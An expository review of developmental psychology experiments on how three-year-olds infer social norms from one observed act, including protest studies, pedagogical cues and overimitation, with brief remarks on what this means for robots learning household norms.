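# Children's learning of norms from single demonstrations as a model for robot norm learning

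## What a norm is, and why one example does not settle it

Children learn many of their community's rules because adults tell them, and others by watching. From about the age of three, they sometimes infer a rule from seeing an act once, without being told that there is a rule. Psychologists study this mostly with invented games and hand puppets. The same ability would be useful in a robot that has to fit into a household or workplace with unwritten rules.

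In one experiment, an adult the child does not know pulls some junk out of a rubbish bag, picks out a damaged snail shell and pushes it forward a little with a piece of wood, for no visible purpose. When a puppet then does something else with the same objects, three-year-olds protest. Marco Schmidt and colleagues, who reported the experiment in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), concluded that the children had gone from "is" to "ought", inferring what everyone has to do from what one person did.

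### Norms and expectations

"Norm" can mean whatever is usual. It may be the norm in a town to go to the bakery on Saturday mornings, but nobody does wrong by staying at home. Only a narrower sense matters for the snail shell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms in that sense as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for various members in different situations.

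Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, give such norms four features. A norm sets a standard of correctness, so people can judge an act wrong by comparing it with the norm. It has normative force, meaning that it gives people a reason to act but leaves them able to do otherwise, unlike the law of gravity, which nobody can violate. It has generality, so the rule about standing in line in a grocery store binds any customer in any store, unlike one customer's liking for order. It is also relative to context, since a player may use her hands in handball but not in soccer. Generality is compatible with this because a norm binds everyone within its scope, which is the people, places, objects and situations to which it applies.

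A child who thinks that the shell has to go forward with the wood is therefore committed to thinking that the puppet made a mistake, that it had a reason to do something else, and that this reason applied to the puppet as much as to the adult.

All this goes beyond expecting the puppet to do as the adult did. A descriptive expectation is a belief about what people will do. Schmidt and Rakoczy compare it to a weather forecast, which is wrong if it predicts rain and the day turns out dry. A normative expectation is a belief about what people ought to do, so when someone jumps the queue, the person is at fault rather than the expectation. An observer can easily confuse the two. Around their first birthday, infants expect different people to use the same word for the same object, but they don't expect them to share the same tastes. Schmidt and Rakoczy count the expectation about words as descriptive,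 because nothing in the infants' behaviour shows that they think a speaker who uses another word has made a mistake.

Some philosophers use a stricter definition. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) discusses Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a normative expectation as a belief that other people expect one to follow the rule. Such a belief requires thinking about other people's thoughts, which is demanding for a three-year-old. Most of the child studies use the looser sense.

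Norms also differ in where the "ought" comes from. Conventional norms are arbitrary. For example, people drive on one side of the road, but the other side would have worked as well. Some conventional norms regulate things people would do anyway, such as eating or greeting each other. Others create the activity itself, which the philosopher John Searle describes with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A shaped piece of wood, for instance, counts as a queen only in chess. Moral norms concern well-being, justice and rights, and are not arbitrary in this way. Norms of instrumental rationality require only that someone who wants an end use suitable means to it. In an example from Brandl and colleagues, a person should take an umbrella to stay dry and should return an umbrella after borrowing it. The first "should" is instrumental and would hold even for someone who lived alone on an island,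 while the second is a social norm.

Conventional norms are especially hard to learn from one example. Someone who watches a tool being used can see that it works, and someone who watches a person get hurt can see what is bad about it. But driving on the left is correct because other drivers expect it and do it themselves, which an observer can't see by watching one car.

### The protest paradigm

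Copying an action does not show that a child has a norm in mind. A toddler who pushes a pawn one square forward has made a legal chess move without knowing any of the rules. Interviews work well with preschoolers but not with much younger children, and Schmidt and Rakoczy, in *Developing an understanding of normativity*, add that interviews test what children know about existing rules rather than whether they understand that a rule is binding. Looking times are also inconclusive, because an infant who stares at an odd act may simply find it unexpected.

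The remaining measure is third-party enforcement, in which a child corrects someone whose act does the child no harm. People may follow a norm only to avoid sanctions, as *The emergence of human prosociality* points out, whereas an unaffected bystander who objects seems to care about the rule itself. An objection is informative, but silence could mean that the child saw no mistake, didn't care, or was shy.

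Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, built an experiment on this idea, and many later studies follow its design. Their first study had 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds, all native German speakers. In a warm-up, a hand puppet called Max got simple tasks wrong, for instance by forgetting a tool, so that the child would get used to his mistakes and to stepping in.

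While Max is away, the experimenter brings out a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end, a building block, and two pieces of wood that fit together into a bat. She pushes the block across the board with the bat until it drops into the gutter, and calls this "daxing". She also lifts one side of the board so that the block slides into the gutter by itself, but treats this as a mistake and says that it is not how daxing goes. The child then has a turn. Max comes back, announces that he is going to dax, and tilts the board. His method also gets the block into the gutter, so the only objection to it is that it breaks the rule.

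In the control condition, the experimenter shows the same two actions as two things one can do with the objects. She names no game and calls neither action a mistake. Max says he is going to show the child something and tilts the board exactly as before. A child who simply prefers the bat should object here too. Each child completes two tasks in each condition.

An observer then coded the videos. An objection in the language of rules, such as "No! It does not go like this!", counted as normative protest. A bare command, such as "Take the stick!", counted as imperative protest. Commands are weaker evidence because a child who just wants to see the stick again might give the same order. They still count as evidence if children give them more often when the act is a mistake than when it isn't.

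Three-year-olds used normative protest significantly more in the game condition than in the control condition, where they rarely protested. Brandl and colleagues put their average at between 0.8 and 1 out of two tasks, so they objected in terms of rules to roughly every second mistake. Two-year-olds showed no reliable difference on this strict measure. When commands also counted as protest, children protested more at the mistake than at the same act in the control condition, and the two ages did not differ significantly. Some children probably stayed silent because they were reluctant to interfere. Those who had stepped in more often during the warm-up also protested more in the game, with a correlation of 0.46, or 0.32 once Rakoczy and colleagues controlled for age.

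This first study left a gap because the children in the control condition had never learned a rule, so they had none to apply or set aside. A second study with 24 three-year-olds closed this gap by teaching the game in both conditions. This version of daxing used a two-coloured block as a die, and players could put a block through the matching hole in a Styrofoam wall only when blue came up. Max then started building with the blocks instead. In one condition he had said that he would dax too, and in the other that he would rather build. The children protested much more when he had said he would dax, although the rule and his actions were the same in both conditions. Two-year-olds who learned a one-step version showed a similar pattern, but they protested with commands rather than by talking about rules.

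So three-year-olds' objections track at least two of the four features, the standard of correctness and the context. They also apply the rule to a newcomer, which is some evidence of generality. Rakoczy and colleagues leave open whether children this young understand that the rule is arbitrary and that daxing could have been a different game. Brandl and colleagues reproduced the protests by acting out the first daxing game with miniature puppets for 32 children aged three to five. Fifteen of the children objected in normative terms, though the study had no control condition. Brandl and colleagues doubt that such objections are enough to prove a grasp of norms.

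### One cup and several hundred rules

In the daxing game, the adult named the activity and said which act was right and which was wrong, so the child only had to apply the rule to Max. The adult with the snail shell gave no such help. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes objects that children in experiments like the second have no evidence of a norm, because they see the behaviour once, from one person, in one context, and nobody affirms it. She uses this to argue that the children are probably not reasoning about norms. Her point about evidence holds whether or not they are, and it applies to any learner.

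Suppose a newcomer to a household watches one of the adults who live there finish her tea, rinse her cup and put it on the left-hand of two shelves in a cupboard. The adult may be following a rule, but this one example does not show which rule. The table lists some candidates for each part of the rule, all consistent with what the newcomer saw.

| Part of the rule | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Required act | Put it on the left shelf; put it on either shelf; put it anywhere off the worktop; put it wherever there is room |
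| Persons | This woman only; the adults of the house; everyone who lives there; visitors too |
| Place | This cupboard; any cupboard in this house; any kitchen anywhere |
| Objects | This cup; all her cups; all cups; all crockery |

Choosing one entry from each row makes a rule, so the table yields 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 192 rules. Some are silly, such as a rule about one particular cup that holds in every kitchen. Others are ordinary but differ in what they imply for the next case. "Adults keep their own cups on the left" and "all crockery goes wherever there is room" both fit the event, but they have different implications for what a child should do with a dirty plate. Each rule could also be a permission instead of a requirement, which makes 384, and the table leaves out the time of day, the rinsing, and which way the handle pointed.

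There may also be no rule. The woman may always use the left shelf out of habit, the right one may have been full, or she may have been thinking about something else. If it is a habit, the newcomer would be correct to form a descriptive expectation, that she will use the left shelf again tomorrow. A newcomer who formed a normative expectation, that she should use it, would have acquired a spurious norm, a rule that nobody in the house holds.

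Watching her for another week would rule out a full shelf or a wandering mind as the explanation, but it wouldn't distinguish a habit from a rule, because both predict that she would put all seven cups on the same shelf. Seeing whether anyone objected when someone else put a cup on the right would distinguish them more quickly, but a learner with one example hasn't seen this.

The observation counts against a rule that all cups go on the right, unless the woman was breaking it. Hundreds of other rules remain possible, so a learner who settles on one must be relying on more than the observation. It may have assumed that people who live together share their arrangements, that deliberate acts usually follow rules, or that cups, unlike things rinsed on a Tuesday, form a natural group. In probability theory, the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence is called a prior.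 Three-year-olds evidently have something that works like a prior, since they object to the puppet after seeing one act. Their assumptions may be wrong, however, since in the case of the snail shell they seem to see a rule where there was none.

A robot that has watched the woman once is in the newcomer's position. This is an inference from the cup example, not a finding of the child studies, but it needs very little beyond the counting above. Suppose the robot must next put away a guest's wine glass. Using the left shelf assumes that the rule covers guests and glasses. Using the nearest free space assumes that the rule doesn't cover them or that there is no rule. Even a machine that only replays the movement relies on an assumption about which features of the movement to keep, because the glass differs from the cup and will not be in quite the same spot. Designers can write such assumptions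 in by hand, or the robot can learn them from earlier training, but the single demonstration can't supply them.

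## What three-year-olds infer from one observed act

The experimenter named the daxing game and said which move was wrong, but she also spoke to the child directly and handled the objects as though she had played before. Any one of these cues might have been enough to produce the protests. To find out which mattered, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, dropped the language of rules and varied two of the other cues independently.

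### Familiar acts and invented ones

Sixty-four children aged 34 to 38 months took part, in four groups of 16. Each child watched an adult do something with unfamiliar objects, had a turn with them, and then watched the puppet Max do something else with them. The groups differed only in how the adult behaved.

For half of the children, the adult presented the act as a lesson. He sat at the child's table, called her by name and made eye contact three times during the act. For the other half, he was a stranger at a separate table who said he was just working there and never looked at anyone. He made a noise as he took the objects out of a box and talked to himself about them so that the children would notice him.

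In each half, the adult seemed either to know the objects or to be making something up. In the first version, the box stood next to him as if it were his own, and he went straight to work, raising a finger and humming as he went through the steps. In the second, he acted as if he had never seen the box before. He asked "Huh, what's that?", held a finger to his chin, and shrugged after each step. He performed the same action without difficulty in both versions.

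Each child saw four such actions. In one, the daxing move, the adult pushed the block with a suction head. In another, the adult put two toy frogs into a plastic case, pulled the case around by its cord and lifted it so the frogs fell out. Nobody named the actions or said there was a right way to do them. The experimenters avoided telling the child "It's your turn", because turns suggest a game, and said "Now, you can have that" instead. Max, who had been asleep, then got the objects and used them differently for about 20 seconds, while the adults looked away and pretended to write.

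On average, children protested in 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult had seemed to know the objects, and in 1.13 when he had seemed to be making up his actions. His apparent familiarity with the objects accounted for about a fifth of the variation in protest. Whether he had addressed the child made no difference (F = 0.01). The number of children in each group who protested at least once followed the same pattern.

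| | Act looked familiar | Act looked invented |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the child | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Overheard by the child | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

These scores include more than appeals to a rule. Schmidt and colleagues counted normative protest, but also commands, pointing at an object that Max had left out, handing it to him, and telling on him to an adult. But Max did the same thing in all four groups, so if the children had simply liked the adult's method, they should have protested equally in each. The difference has to come from how the children understood the adult.

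Children may have protested more when the act looked familiar only because they had copied it more often, so Max was departing from what they had just done themselves. They copied the act in full in an average of 2.56 of the four tasks when it looked familiar, against 1.75 when it looked invented. Schmidt and colleagues checked this explanation by looking at full and partial copying separately. When children had copied the adult in full, they protested in 70% of tasks if the act had looked familiar and 42% if it had looked invented. When they had copied only partially, the figures were 48% and 16%. So the adult's manner made a difference even between children who had copied to the same extent.

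Schmidt and colleagues go further and conclude that children read the act as a rule whether or not they imitated it. Their figures don't quite support that, because there was almost no protest in the 20 tasks where the child had not copied the adult at all. Those tasks came from only 11 children, though, who may have lost interest or not been watching.

As in the daxing study, the warm-up had taught children that Max gets things wrong and that they may correct him, and an experimenter asked any child who held back to help him. All four groups had the same warm-up, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it may partly explain the overall level of protest. More than half of the children in the "invented" groups protested at least once, although they had watched an adult who clearly didn't know what the objects were for.

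Schmidt and colleagues accept that the warm-up may have made children critical of Max, but they also suggest that children may assume that what other people do follows a norm unless they have a reason to think otherwise. Children would then start out as "promiscuous normativists", a phrase modelled on the psychologist Deborah Kelemen's "promiscuous teleologists", her name for young children who see a purpose in all kinds of things. In 2011 this explanation was only a conjecture, because all four groups had seen acts that could be taken to follow a rule.

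It is also unclear what the children were responding to in the adult who knew the objects. He seemed to have done this before, but he also seemed confident, appeared to have a plan, and seemed to own the box. Schmidt and colleagues think the children responded to his apparent experience, because an adult's familiarity with strange objects suggests that people in this culture know them and have a way of using them. They concede that it could equally suggest a private habit. The design also doesn't rule out ownership, since a child might think the owner of a box decides how others use its contents.

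Some independent evidence supports the idea that children look for signs of knowledge. In an experiment by Rakoczy, Hamann and colleagues (2010), children saw a reliable and an unreliable person play the same new game in different ways. They preferred to learn from the reliable person and protested when the unreliable one played it his own way. However, these children already knew that they were watching a game.

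### Junk and accidents

*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* reports the later experiment with the snail shell, which tested the conjecture about a default assumption. It gave children even less evidence of a norm than the invented acts of 2011 did. An adult took tools out of a bag, or junk out of a rubbish bag, and briefly did something with them that had no apparent purpose. The adult said "Look!", made no comment, or did it seemingly by accident and said "Oops!". The children inferred a norm in every version except the accidental one.

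The use of junk matters because the objects in the 2011 study looked designed for a use. A plastic case with cords and frogs suggests that there is a proper way to play with it, so a child who objects to what Max does may be objecting to a misuse of the toy. A damaged snail shell has no intended use, and pushing it with a piece of wood achieves nothing that the puppet fails to achieve. If the children saw a mistake, it can only have been about how the action is supposed to be done.

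The accident supplies the comparison that was missing in 2011. If a child corrects a puppet whenever it departs from what she has just seen, she should also correct it when what she saw was an accident. Children did not infer a norm in that case, so a critical attitude towards puppets can't be the whole explanation. They seem to draw the inference because the adult acted on purpose. This condition is sensible, since someone who accidentally drops a cup on the kitchen floor isn't showing others where cups belong.

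In the 2011 experiment, children protested in about 62% of the tasks when the act had looked familiar and in about 28% when it had looked improvised. In 2016, an improvised act with rubbish was enough to draw protest. These results are consistent if an intentional act is enough to suggest a norm to children and signs of familiarity make the norm seem more likely. Both kinds of act in 2011 were intentional, so on this reading that experiment measured how much familiarity adds to an inference children already draw from an intentional act.

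The staging may also have mattered. In the 2011 study, the improvising adult asked what the objects were and shrugged after every step, which gave the children positive evidence that he was not following a rule. An adult who silently pushes a shell forward gives no such evidence, even if an older observer would guess that there is no rule about it. This is an inference from comparing the two designs, and testing it would require an adult to push the same shell with and without the shrug.

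By 2016 Schmidt and his co-authors were presenting promiscuous normativity as a finding and describing it as a natural and proactive tendency. *Children overeagerly seeking social rules*, a short notice about the experiment from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, says the children infer norms "even where adults see none". These are spurious norms, in the sense used in the cup example, and children of this age seem to acquire them easily.

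Adults perform deliberate acts all day in front of three-year-olds, who can't be treating every one as a rule. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello wrote in 2011 that children must infer norms more selectively in daily life than in the laboratory. The experiments remove much of the information that would let them be selective. A child at home knows whether her father always stirs his coffee a certain way and whether her mother does it differently. In the experiment, she sees one act in isolation, receives the same objects, and then watches a puppet receive them too. It would be odd if she did not suspect that the act had some importance. The studies therefore show how little evidence can be enough for a child to infer a norm, but they are much weaker evidence of how many spurious norms an ordinary three-year-old holds.

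### Does it matter whether the adult is teaching?

A well-known theory would have predicted different results. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely hold that humans have a specialised ability to learn from teaching, which they call natural pedagogy. According to the theory, an adult who makes eye contact with a child or says her name signals that what comes next is for her benefit, and this changes how the child interprets what she sees. Suppose an adult presses a knob on a toy and the toy lights up. A child who just happened to see this might remember that this toy lit up that time. A child whom the adult first addressed by name should tend to conclude that toys of this kind light up when someone presses the knob.

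The theory is about general knowledge rather than norms, but norms are also general. A child who takes an act as a one-off event has no reason to expect Max to do the same. Schmidt and colleagues therefore used the theory to predict that children who had received the small lesson would copy and protest more than children who had watched a stranger at another table.

Children protested about as often after overhearing the familiar act (14 of 16) as after being taught it (15 of 16). Addressing the child also made no difference when the act looked invented. That is an equal problem for Csibra and Gergely's theory, which predicts that the teaching signals would make that act look general too. A defender could reply that the overheard adult was teaching in a weak sense, since he sat close to the child, handled toy-like things and made his attitude obvious. Schmidt and colleagues answer that he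 didn't make eye contact or use the child's name, the signals Csibra and Gergely stress, and that familiarity mattered as much with those signals as without them. With 64 children, the experiment could have missed a small effect of teaching but is unlikely to have missed a large one.

Even two-year-olds can learn what a tool is for without being taught. Phillips, Seston and Kelemen (2012) had them watch someone who wasn't addressing them use an unfamiliar tool, either on a monitor or through a window. Watching for less than 40 seconds was enough for them to form a lasting idea of what kind of tool it was.

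Other experiments, however, found that teaching does matter. Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman showed preschoolers that a new object could do something, then let them try other objects that looked identical but did not work. Nearly all the children expected these objects to work too, whether or not they had been taught. But those who had seen a deliberate demonstration for their benefit kept trying for longer despite the failures.

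Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, asked whether the same is true of norms. Forty-eight three-year-olds watched an adult perform two actions, the daxing move and lifting a small bell into a can with a hook. For some children, the adult first said their name and "Look!" The others watched a stranger perform the actions for herself at another table. Five puppets then came in one after another and used the objects differently from the adult but all in the same way, for instance by turning the can over to cover the bell. While one puppet acted, the other four were asleep, so none could have been copying another.

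With the first puppet, the lesson made no difference, as in 2011. With the second puppet, children who had received the lesson made an average of 0.42 normative protests across the two tasks, compared with 0.13 for the others. The two groups did not differ in commands and hints, which averaged 0.58 and 0.54. With the third, fourth and fifth puppets, the groups again showed no reliable difference of any kind.

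"Longer" here means for one more puppet, and the numbers are small. If the two groups were of equal size, the averages amount to about ten normative protests in one group and three in the other. The result is more credible because Butler and colleagues had predicted a difference at the second puppet and none at the first, so they did not pick out the one comparison in five that happened to show a difference. It also matches what Butler and Markman had found with objects. But a larger experiment would be needed to show how strong the effect is.

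Unlike the 2011 design, this one had the adult announce what she was doing in both groups, with words such as "Now I'm daxing". This could matter because a name suggests that the activity already exists and that others know it, so the children who only overheard her had more information than the act alone provided.

Butler and colleagues treat each additional puppet as evidence that people don't follow the rule. That is a natural reading, though a norm can still hold however many people break it. If five drivers in a row ignore a red light, an adult is more likely to conclude that they are bad drivers than that red no longer means stop. Children who have seen one person do something one way and several puppets do it another way have less reason to keep believing in the norm, because that one person was their only evidence for it. They may also have grown tired of correcting puppets that took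 no notice, but tiredness would affect both groups alike, so it doesn't explain the difference at the second puppet.

The strong version of natural pedagogy therefore looks wrong for norms. Three-year-olds can treat an act as general and binding without being taught, and the signals of teaching do not seem to make them more ready to do so. The evidence better supports a weaker version, in which these signals make children more confident in a norm they would have inferred anyway. Butler and colleagues take this position, which also fits the snail shell example, where saying "Look!" was unnecessary.

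### What other people do and say

The five puppets contradicted the adult after the children had already formed a view. Hardecker, Vreden and Alcan (2023), in *Is the majority always right?*, studied what happens when the disagreement comes first. Their 180 participants were four and five years old, older than the children in most of these experiments. They watched videos of children their age dropping balls into three coloured tubes on top of a box. In one condition, three children each put one ball into the same tube. In another, a fourth child also put three balls into a different tube, so the two tubes received the same number of balls and differed only in how many children had used them. In the control condition, two children each favoured a different tube.

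Children who had seen a unanimous group mostly copied it, and they protested when a puppet chose another tube. Both copying and protest dropped when the video included a single dissenter. This suggests that children of this age notice whether people agree and do not just follow the majority. The experiment is less direct evidence of whether they suspect a norm in the first place, because the experimenter had told them they would win a surprise if they played the game correctly, so they already knew there was a correct way to play.

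Who performs the act also seems to matter. Hardecker and colleagues describe earlier work by Rakoczy and others in which three- and four-year-olds saw an adult and another child play a game differently. They copied and enforced the adult's way much more than the child's. A group of other children can evidently influence them too, at least when nobody in the group disagrees and there is no adult to follow instead.

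An objection, as in the cup example, would be stronger evidence than any of this. *From imitation to implementation*, a study of 120 two- and three-year-olds, compared children who saw an adult enforce a norm with children who saw only the action. Those who had seen the enforcement protested more when someone later did what the adult had objected to. It made no difference whether the adult had corrected the child or someone else. Only the three-year-olds also enforced a norm about a new action.

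In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children of three and a half chose what they wanted to use at a pretend tea party, then heard an adult or another child recommend something else. They gave up their own choice more often when the speaker presented the alternative as what people always do than when the speaker presented it as a personal preference. The effect did not depend on whether the speaker was an adult. Children who heard the alternative presented as a norm still switched only 28% of the time, and the experiment measured what they did themselves, not what they would demand of someone else. The result does indicate that three-year-olds treat a stated preference as less binding than a stated norm. None of the adults in the 2011 and 2016 experiments said that they were doing something because they liked it, and such a remark might well have reduced the protests.

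### Ways of playing that children make up

In all these cases the child might have believed that other people already knew the rule, which she couldn't believe about a rule she had made up herself. Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello (2014), in *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms*, gave groups of three five-year-olds a task without adult guidance. The children developed norms about how to do it and taught them to newcomers in general, objective language, as facts about how the game works. But they had arrived at these norms together, and people can create a real convention by agreeing on one.

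Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026), in *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, tested whether the agreement mattered. They asked 128 five-year-olds to invent a way to play with a toy while some puppets were present. Some children invented it with the puppets and then played it with them, others invented it alone and then played it with the puppets, and another group invented and played it alone. A new puppet then arrived and used the toy differently. The children protested at similar rates in all these conditions, including the one in which nobody else had played their way.

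In a second experiment with 64 three-year-olds, the children also protested, but at lower rates. It did not seem to matter in either age group whether the experimenter had asked for a game with rules or merely for a way to play. The three-year-olds may have protested less because they were less convinced that the newcomer was wrong, or just because they were more reluctant to say so.

These results count against one explanation of the 2011 experiment. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that an adult's familiarity with the objects matters because it points to an existing practice in the culture. But a child who has just invented a way of playing also protests, even though no such practice exists. Although believing that others already do it this way may strengthen the inference, protest does not seem to depend on that belief.

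It is less clear that the children were mistaken. The person who invents a game normally decides its rules, so a child who objects to the newcomer may be making a rule, whereas the child with the snail shell mistakenly thought an act followed an existing one. In that case the norm would be real, though new and supported by only one child. This interpretation fits the solitary players less well, since they had not been setting rules for anyone until the new puppet picked up the toy. If Heyes is right in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that such protests are reactions to a broken expectation, neither interpretation is needed.

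### The cues and their effects

The table sorts the cues by what they did to the children's protests. The children were three-year-olds unless it gives another age.

| Effect | Cue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An adult does something on purpose, even once, briefly and with junk | *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* |
| Trigger | The child devises a way of playing, with others or alone (three and five years) | Wolf and colleagues |
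| Strengthen | The adult handles the objects as if they were familiar | Schmidt and colleagues |
| Strengthen | The adult addresses the child; this prolongs normative protest but does not raise it at first | Butler and colleagues |
| Strengthen | An adult objects when someone breaks the norm (two and three years) | *From imitation to implementation* |
| Strengthen | Several children all act the same way (four and five years) | Hardecker and colleagues |
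| Weaken | The adult is visibly puzzled and makes the act up | Schmidt and colleagues |
| Weaken | One child in the video acts differently from the rest (four and five years) | Hardecker and colleagues |
| Block | The act looks like an accident | *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* |

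## Copying unnecessary steps and treating them as required

A child who suspects a rule still has to work out what it requires. If the woman with the teacup was following a rule, it might cover both the rinsing and the choice of shelf, or only the shelf. Psychologists have studied this question through overimitation, the copying of steps that are visibly unnecessary for the result.

The standard task goes back to Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005). As Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues recount in *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies, Horner and Whiten showed three- and four-year-olds and young chimpanzees how to get a treat out of a puzzle box, using some steps that did nothing. When the box was opaque, neither species could see which steps were useless, and both tended to copy them all. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the useless steps, but the children went on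 copying them.

Later studies found no overimitation in bonobos or orangutans either, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021). Human toddlers of 16 to 21 months rarely overimitate, as Neuroscience News reports in *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet*, but adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschoolers do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* (2012). *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016) reports the same behavior outside the laboratory, where children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment copied a stranger's pointless actions on a puzzle box.

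The chimpanzees learned better than the children if the only thing to learn was how to get the treat. Researchers disagree about what else the children thought they were learning.

### Do children think the step works?

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argued that the children mistakenly believe the unnecessary steps are needed to make the box work. Children grow up among devices whose workings they can't see, so it is usually useful to assume that whatever an adult deliberately does to an unfamiliar object is necessary. On this causal account, children assume this automatically, even when they can see that a step has no effect.

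If so, children should find it hard to stop copying useless steps, even when someone tries to make them stop, as Lyons and colleagues did. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot such steps. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of ordinary containers, adding a useless step each time, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised the children for saying that the feather was unnecessary. He then took a toy turtle out of a new, largely transparent object, again with a useless step, told the child to get it out however she liked, and left the room.

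Children who watched a man open new objects still copied his useless step, even after training. Another 62 children had the same training but did not see him open the objects, and few of them performed the step. Depending on the object, the odds of performing it were about 5, 22 or 147 times higher for the children who had watched. Among those who had watched, the children who did best in the training copied the step as much as the others.

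The experimenter then announced that the study was over, handed out a prize, and asked the child to check quickly whether an assistant had put the turtles back. Copying did not reliably decline on two of the three objects. In another experiment, he warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them to leave it out. They copied as often as children who had not heard the warning.

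The same 29 children also saw an object made of two halves, with the useless step on one half and the useful step on the other. They copied the useless step much more often when a connector joined the halves than when there was a gap between them. With the gap, they did it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration. This is good evidence for the causal account, because a child who copies for fun or to please the adult has no reason to care about the gap. But the sample was small and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

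Other experiments reviewed by Hoehl and colleagues suggest that children can stop copying unnecessary steps. McGuigan and Robertson (2015) also declared an experiment over, using children of similar ages, and most of those who had been copying the useless steps then went straight for the reward. Hoehl, Zettersten and others (2014) taught five-year-olds a long method and then had a second friendly adult show them a short one. The children switched, although they were alone with the box and nobody had told them the long method was wrong.

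Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged five to eight with simple, familiar objects. Copying increased with age. The children who copied a useless step were more likely to call it silly afterwards, so it seems unlikely that they believed it was needed.

A child could also come to believe that a step works by reasoning about why the adult bothered with it. Daphna Buchsbaum and her co-authors have modelled this as a probability calculation, which Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020), in *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*, apply to a box that dispenses stickers. An adult performs action A and then action B, and a sticker comes out. A hypothesis *h* specifies which actions are needed. Given the actions *a* and the outcome *o*, its probability is

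P(*h* | *a*, *o*) ∝ P(*o* | *a*, *h*) × P(*a* | *h*) × P(*h*)

The first term on the right is the probability that these actions would release a sticker if *h* were true. The middle term is the probability that the adult would choose these actions if *h* were true, which depends on what the adult is trying to do. The last term is the prior, which is low for an action on a separate box.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that a child is 25% sure that actions A and B are both needed to get a sticker and 75% sure that B is enough. The child then sees an adult do A and then B, when she could have done B alone. If the adult was fiddling with the box without looking, the child learns nothing about which actions are needed and stays at 25%. If the adult wanted the sticker and chose at random among the methods that work, she would always do both actions when both are needed, but only half the time when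 B is enough. Seeing both actions therefore doubles the odds that both are needed from 1:3 to 2:3, and the child becomes 40% sure. A helpful teacher would be even less likely to include an unnecessary step, so a child who takes the adult for a teacher should become more than 40% sure.

Buchsbaum and colleagues found that three- to five-year-olds copied an implausible action faithfully when the adult was teaching them, and less when she acted on purpose but ignored them. Tecwyn and colleagues gave the same task to 42 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months. The toddlers copied action A more often when the adult performed it on the box that held the stickers, but it made no difference whether she was teaching, acting for herself or not paying attention.

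The preschoolers' results fit poorly with the 2014 experiment, in which five-year-olds at first copied useless actions about equally from an adult who spoke to them and from a stranger who ignored them. Communication mattered only when a second adult showed them the short method. Children who had learned the long method from a friendly adult kept using it if the second adult ignored them. Butler and colleagues' five-puppet experiment had a similar result for norms, where teaching made a difference only after children had seen conflicting behaviour.

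### Is the step part of the activity?

On the normative account, children may know that a useless tap does nothing to the box and still take it to be part of what the adult was doing. Similarly, a soccer player who carries the ball over the goal line in her hands gets it into the goal but doesn't score.

Before children took their turn, Ben Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) asked them what they were going to do and why. Hoehl and colleagues report that most planned to perform both the useful and the useless step. They could explain the useful step, but many said they didn't know why they would do the useless one, or weren't sure whether the reward depended on it. A child who firmly believed that the useless step was needed to open the box should have said so, although children can't always put their beliefs into words. The children didn't state a clear rule either, but seemed to think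 they should do the step without knowing what kind of "should" it was.

Copying alone doesn't show why a child repeats an unnecessary step. She might tap a box because she thinks tapping opens it, because she wants to be like the adult, or because she thinks tapping is part of the game. Her reaction when somebody else skips the tap and still gets the reward should depend on which reason she had. If she thought the tap was necessary, she has just learned that it isn't. If she wanted to be like the adult, she has no obvious reason to care what others do. She should still see a mistake only if she thinks tapping is part of the game.

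Kenward (2012) found that three- to five-year-olds object when a puppet leaves out a useless step, such as knocking a jewel before putting it back. But Brandl and colleagues point out that the children objected significantly more when the puppet polished jewels with a black marker instead of a cloth. The children also objected more to the marker than to the puppet breaking a convention by sorting the jewels incorrectly by colour. Brandl and colleagues interpret the objection to the marker as involving only a norm of instrumental rationality.

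A protest alone does not show what kind of norm a child has in mind. The comparison is imperfect because a marker also dirties the jewel, and children may have wanted to prevent the damage. Still, the comparison suggests that children who treat a pointless step as required don't treat it as especially important.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, tested the normative account more directly with 95 children aged three and five. In one of three games, the experimenter turned a clock hand on a separate box. This had no effect. She then lifted some barriers so that a marble rolled down and rang a bell. For half of the children, she emphasised the method by first showing them how the bell rang, then saying she would show them something else, which she called "daxing". For the others, she emphasised the goal by skipping the preview and announcing that she was going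 to ring the bells. A puppet then rang the bell twice, once with the useless step and once without it.

Every child copied the useless step at least once before the puppet played, and all but one copied it at least once afterwards, although the overall rate of copying fell. About half of the children objected at least once when the puppet left the step out. They objected in 29% of those trials, and hardly ever when the puppet included the step. Most clear objections (84%) used the language of rules. Children objected more when the experimenter had emphasised the method. This was also true of objections made after the bell had rung, which are hard to explain as confusion about the mechanism.

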